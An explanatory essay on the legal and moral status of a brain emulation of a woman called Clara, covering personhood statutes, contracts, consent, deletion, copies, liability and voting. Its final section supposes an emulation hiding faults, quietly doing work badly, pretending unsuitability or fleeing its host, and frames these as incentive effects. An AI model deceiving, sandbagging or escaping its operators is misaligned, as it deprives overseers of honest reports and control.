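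The company needs Clara to be dead before it scans her brain. In 1992 a California appeal court heard the case of Thomas Donaldson, a mathematician with an inoperable brain tumour, who wanted a cryonics team to preserve him before the tumour destroyed his mind. Griffith's *Donaldson v. Van de Kamp* reports that the court held he had no constitutional right to this, and that nobody had a constitutional right to help him commit suicide. According to vLex's *Donaldson v. Lungren*, state officials argued that he "could not consent to his murder". A team that scanned Clara's brain a day early could face a murder charge, whatever she had signed. California has since legalised assisted dying, and Fight Aging!'s *First Cryopreservation Following Use of Assisted Death Legislation in California* (2019) describes a preservation after such a death, which let the team plan its timing.

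Ownership of the scan is less clear. In 1990 California's Supreme Court ruled that a leukaemia patient, John Moore, did not own the cells that his doctors had turned into a commercial product, though he could sue them for hiding their financial interest. By the same reasoning, the company would probably own the scan, and Clara's family would have to rely on her contract to limit its use.

Privacy law would offer only a little protection. The European Union's data protection regulation does not cover the dead, though member countries can add their own rules. US medical privacy rules last for 50 years after death, but they bind healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors, and a research company may be none of these. In Europe, Clara's husband might have a better claim than her estate, because he is alive and her memories of his illnesses and debts are information about him, at least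 once somebody can read them.

Clara's voice may have more legal protection than her memories. The law firm Orrick lists a right to sue anyone who knowingly publishes a person's voice or likeness without permission. Tennessee law grants this right and lets heirs inherit it. Clara's children might be able to stop the company from broadcasting the emulation's voice, even if the emulation could not.

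### Would the emulation be a person?

A legal person doesn't have to be human. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) describes two main theories of legal personhood. The orthodox theory defines a legal person as anything with legal rights or duties, which is how corporations, ships and cities qualify. The bundle theory treats personhood as a cluster of particular rights and responsibilities, such as fundamental rights and liability for harm. An emulation could qualify under either theory, but the bundle theory makes it easier to imagine a partial status, such as having a right to a lawyer but no right to vote.

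Several American states have ruled out legal personhood for artificial intelligence. Idaho was the first, with a 2022 law, reprinted in Idaho Pressbooks' *Idaho Legislation*, which provides that "artificial intelligence" and "inanimate objects", among other things, "shall not be granted personhood". Utah followed in 2024 with a longer list that includes weather and astronomical objects, and barred both courts and lawmakers from recognising anything on it as a legal person.

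Neither state defined artificial intelligence. Clara's emulation could argue that its intelligence is natural, since nobody designed it, and has moved to a new machine. It would probably still lose, because the state could call the machine an inanimate object. The Utah Legislature's *Legal Personhood* (2024) also defines a human being as "a member of the species classified as Homo sapiens". Clara met that definition, but her emulation would have trouble proving that it does too, because it is a program without cells or DNA.

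The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361* (2023) excludes artificial intelligence and inanimate objects from the definition of "person". Liebman points out that this only defines the word in the state's statutes and does not forbid anyone to grant personhood, so it restricts an emulation less than the laws of Idaho and Utah do.

Tennessee's law, enacted in April 2026, would be harder for an emulation to avoid. According to the official summary in FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025), a person does not include "a software program, computer hardware, or any type of machine", and an emulation is plainly a software program. Orrick adds that the law also excludes artificial intelligence from the terms "human being", "life" and "natural person".

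Ohio legislators have proposed the most detailed rules. Their bill, *H. B. No. 469*, defines AI as "any software, machine, or system capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions" that produces outputs by computation, which describes an emulation almost perfectly. The bill would declare all such systems nonsentient and void their marriages. They could not own property or manage a company, and anything they earned would belong to whoever was responsible for them. TechNet, an industry group, complains that the definition could cover nearly any software, according to News From The States. The bill was still in an Ohio House committee in April 2026.

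Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2, but it stalled in the Senate (HPPR, *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order*, 2026). A Kentucky representative announced another in September (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026).

These legislators were thinking about present-day AI. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) gives its examples in the title. The sponsor of Oklahoma's bill said AI should have no more rights "than a hammer would", according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. Many supporters also want to stop companies from blaming their software for accidents. That aim is sensible for emulations too, but a legislature could make the company liable and still give the emulation some rights.

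The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) objects that none of these laws has an expiry date or requires a scientific review. It suggests a ten-year limit, or a compulsory review if a body such as the National Academies finds that the science has changed. Any later legislature could repeal the laws, so the article goes too far in complaining that they settle the question permanently. But an emulation could not vote and would need other people to campaign for repeal.

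A court might also strike down a law. The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) argues that Utah's law is vague and unconstitutional, and the case was still pending in June 2026. In 2022 the same group failed to persuade New York's highest court that Happy, an elephant, could challenge her captivity as a person would. An emulation would have a stronger case, because it could explain what it wanted and understand legal duties. Liebman notes that judges in such cases tend to refer advocates to the legislature, but the legislatures of Idaho and Utah have already refused them.

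An emulation may be able to get around these laws through a corporation, because they don't apply to corporations. A friend could set up a company that owned the emulation's hardware and agreed to follow the emulation's instructions. Ohio's bill would make this harder by barring AI from serving as a company's officer, director or manager.

### Must the emulation keep Clara's promises?

A contract to perform personal work normally ends when the worker dies, and an emulation that is not a legal person cannot make a new one. Utah's definition of personhood covers obligations as well as rights, so without legal personhood Clara's emulation could not owe the company anything there. Having no obligations would do little to protect the emulation while the company controls the computer it runs on.

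The company's promises matter more, if a human can enforce them. Clara's executor could sue if the company broke one, but would struggle to show that the estate had lost money. Clara would do better to give a friend or an organisation the right to inspect and sue, and to set a penalty of, say, $10 million for each unauthorised copy. She could also leave money in trust for the emulation. American states allow trusts for the care of pets, which can't own property either, though many limit trusts for other private purposes to 21 years.

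Under the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's principles for medical research, participants can withdraw at any time without reprisal. If the emulation is Clara, it can withdraw, and if it is somebody else, it never consented. Either way, the company can't rely on Clara's signature alone, even though the emulation remembers signing.

The law may not require the company to follow either conclusion. The Declaration is not a law, and US federal research rules define a human subject as a living individual. Clara is dead, and no statute treats her emulation as alive. The Declaration covers research on identifiable human data, so an ethics committee could still review the project, but it might treat the emulation as a data file.

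Unlike a patient going home from hospital, an emulation that left the study would still need hardware costing $40,000 an hour. Its right to withdraw would therefore amount to a right to be switched off, unless someone had set aside money to run it. The company could store the emulation cheaply and promise to restart it when computers cost less. Bostrom and Shulman similarly suggest saving copies of early AI systems that people have to restrict for safety, and compensating them once the danger has passed.

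If the emulation stayed but refused to work, it might have no legal protection. The Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution bans slavery, but in 2012 a federal judge dismissed a claim that SeaWorld was enslaving its orcas, ruling that the amendment protects only humans. Clara's emulation would have a better argument than an orca, but a court would first have to agree to hear it.

Bostrom and Shulman propose that an AI capable of informed consent should not work without giving it. They also warn that consent isn't always enough, since one unusually compliant individual could copy itself into a large, exploited underclass. Clara's contract addresses this by requiring separate agreement to copying. It should also specify how many copies each agreement covers, because an emulation might welcome one copy as a companion but be horrified by a thousand.

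### Would switching it off be a killing?

Murder is the unlawful killing of a human being, so a prosecutor would struggle to charge anyone with murdering an emulation. If the company running the emulation had guaranteed two years of running time, stopping early would be a breach of contract. Without such a guarantee, stopping the emulation would legally resemble deleting a file. A burglar who wiped the emulation would be committing a crime against the company rather than the emulation.

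The moral questions are harder. *Can software suffer?* (2014), a publisher's summary of an article by Sandberg, raises two: when people may "kill" or "revive" an emulation, and what it means to end one version while others keep running. Pausing Clara's emulation until a fixed date is much like giving a patient an anaesthetic, but if the emulation is conscious, deleting every saved copy against its wishes is much like killing it. A pause with no end date could come to resemble killing without anyone deciding that it should, and a company running out of money would have good reason to leave the date open.

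All of this is uncertain because nobody can prove that an emulation feels anything. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones, because an emulation might have any mental property its original had. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* quotes him as writing that if pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, "the same cruel impulse is present" in pinching an emulated mouse's tail.

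For Clara's emulation, this would mean pain relief, a way to report distress, and an ethics committee with the power to stop a test. If the emulation felt nothing, these protections would waste some of the company's effort, but without them the company might torture someone. The analogy helps less with things that never happen to patients, such as being restored from an earlier backup, because hospitals have no rules for them.

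Bostrom and Shulman similarly propose that two beings with the same functions and experiences have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. Because an owner could abuse a mind unseen inside a private computer, they also suggest an equivalent of child protection services. Its inspectors, like Shulman's treaty inspectors, could be digital minds that report any crime and then forget what they saw.

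*Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"*, a reply posted online, calls the paper's list too conservative and too anthropomorphic, likening it to an adaptation of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights for minds it doesn't fit. This objection is reasonable for unfamiliar kinds of AI, but weaker for an emulation of a woman who had human rights until she died.

### Does a repeated life count twice?

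The company might test its software by starting Clara's emulation from the same saved state a hundred times and asking it the same questions. If each run were an identical hour of pain, would a hundred runs be worse than one?

In *Replication Ethics*, Kent (2019) imagines that Alice is 21 and dying, and that an emulation could live out a good life for her in a sealed computer. We could run that life N times, identical in every detail, or give N different people one life each. If the value of lives adds up, the two choices are equally good, and repeating Alice's life is cheaper because it needs only one scan.

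Kent finds it hard to believe that a billion identical copies of one person would be as good as a billion different people. He calls the view that the copies are worth less "replication inferiority". A stronger view, "replication futility", is that repeating a life adds nothing. One argument for futility is that if consciousness depends only on how a system processes information, the number of machines doing the processing may not matter. Kent notes that even counting the machines is hard, since one could divide every wire of a single computer and describe the result as several computers running in parallel. Bostrom and Shulman instead hold that two runs of a program produce twice as much experience as one.

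Kent writes about good lives, but the same reasoning could apply to suffering. The hundred tests on Clara's emulation would amount to a hundred hours of pain if every run counts, but only one hour if repeats add nothing, a conclusion that would strongly favor the company.

Tiny differences between the runs wouldn't settle the matter. Kent argues that changing the shade of one pixel in a life can hardly change its value, so a nearly identical life should count almost exactly as an identical one. Somebody would then have to decide how similar two lives must be before they are discounted, and he worries that such a rule could discount the lives of existing people who resemble one another. Copies that talk to different people soon diverge, so in practice the problem mostly concerns repeated tests. Counting every run separately would be the cautious rule, and easier to enforce because an inspector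 could read the number of runs from the computer's records.

### Liability and votes for copies

Suppose a copy commits fraud an hour before its scheduled end. Afterward, the victim has nobody to sue, and nobody can punish the copy. Hanson suggests that a copy family could share liability through insurance, so the victim could claim on the family's policy. The family would then have a reason to watch its members and stop copying the careless ones, whom it would know better than outsiders would.

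However, insurance works best when customers rarely make claims at the same time, and copies share their flaws. If each copy in a family of 100 has a 1% chance per year of causing $1 million in damage, the family's expected bill is $1 million a year. If the risks are independent, the family will hardly ever face more than five claims in a year. But if a shared weakness makes all the copies fail together, the family has a 1% chance each year of a $100 million bill. A small family couldn't cover that alone, so it would need an outside insurer, which would probably insist on testing the emulation first.

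Making related copies pay compensation together is easier to justify than punishing them together. Bostrom and Shulman compare related copies to earlier and later stages of one person, who stays responsible for what he did last year. As with promises, the comparison works for a fraud planned before the copying, but not for one that a single copy thought of afterwards. Bostrom and Shulman also point out that threats of personal punishment won't deter groups whose members willingly sacrifice themselves, and suggest penalties aimed at the group's goals or at whoever created it.

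If emulations could vote, anyone able to mass-produce loyal copies could win elections. At first, running one copy for election day would cost nearly $1 million, at $40,000 an hour. If hardware fell to $20,000 a year per copy, the same day would cost about $55, and 5,000 votes would cost about $274,000. A minimum voting age wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because each copy of a 40-year-old would remember 40 years of life.

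Bostrom and Shulman conclude that societies must either regulate the creation of such minds or change the rule of one person, one vote. They think the law could limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, even though those copies have the same moral status as anyone else, because this would remove a reason for making them. One simple method would be to give each copy family a single shared vote, so the twelve families of a hundred copies described earlier would have twelve votes among 1,200 emulations. That seems reasonable on the day of copying but unfair after 20 years, when members of a family might support different parties and hold different jobs. Alternatively, a copy could receive its own vote only after living separately for some years.

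If every new copy could claim a basic income, an emulation could multiply its family's income by copying itself, so Bostrom and Shulman expect that a universal safety net would also require limits on copying.

### How would legal status change an emulation's behaviour?

Nobody has studied how legal status would affect an emulation's willingness to cooperate, but that status would change what the emulation stood to gain or lose. The table compares an emulation that is company property with one that has wages, a lawyer and a right to refuse changes to its mind.

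| Situation | Company property | Wages, a lawyer and a right to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| It notices that its memory is getting worse | May hide the problem, in case the company restores an older save | Can ask for help without risking the last few months of its life |
| The company asks for fifty copies | Agrees, or pretends to be unsuitable | Negotiates the number, the pay and what happens afterwards |
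| A manager orders something illegal | Obeys, or quietly does the job badly | Refuses and calls the lawyer |
| A rival offers it a home | Has little to lose by fleeing | Has savings and legal protection to lose |

The first row matters most for research. Clara's company wants to know whether its brain model is accurate, and the emulation may notice a fault before anyone else. But if the emulation could lose three months of memories by reporting the fault, it has a reason to lie about it.

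An emulation might cooperate even if it were legally property, because it believed in the research, liked the staff or feared deletion. An emulation with rights could still be selfish or disloyal, or use its lawyer to delay a necessary safety test. But the company would learn about more of its grievances early enough to address them.

Fleeing would be difficult under either arrangement, since at first only a large company or a government could afford to host the emulation. If the emulation were property, its escape would legally be theft, and its new host would be holding stolen goods. A country that recognised emulations as people could offer them refuge, and would gain their skills and their developer's secrets. The prospect of refuge would give developers in places like Tennessee a reason to isolate their emulations, and the emulations another reason to leave.

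Liability rules could have the same effect. Ohio's bill would make the owner or user responsible for any harm an AI system caused and would give the emulation's earnings to whoever was responsible for it. An owner would then want to restrict the emulation's contacts and watch it closely, while the emulation would have no money of its own to lose by misbehaving. If it could keep some wages, and victims could claim compensation from them, it would have a personal reason to be careful.

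Much of this could happen before any change in the law. Clara's company could pay an independent lawyer to speak for the emulation, hold its wages in a trust, and promise not to copy, edit or restore it without permission. Clara would have to ask for these terms before she signed, because afterwards the emulation might be the only one who wanted them, and it would have no right to sue.
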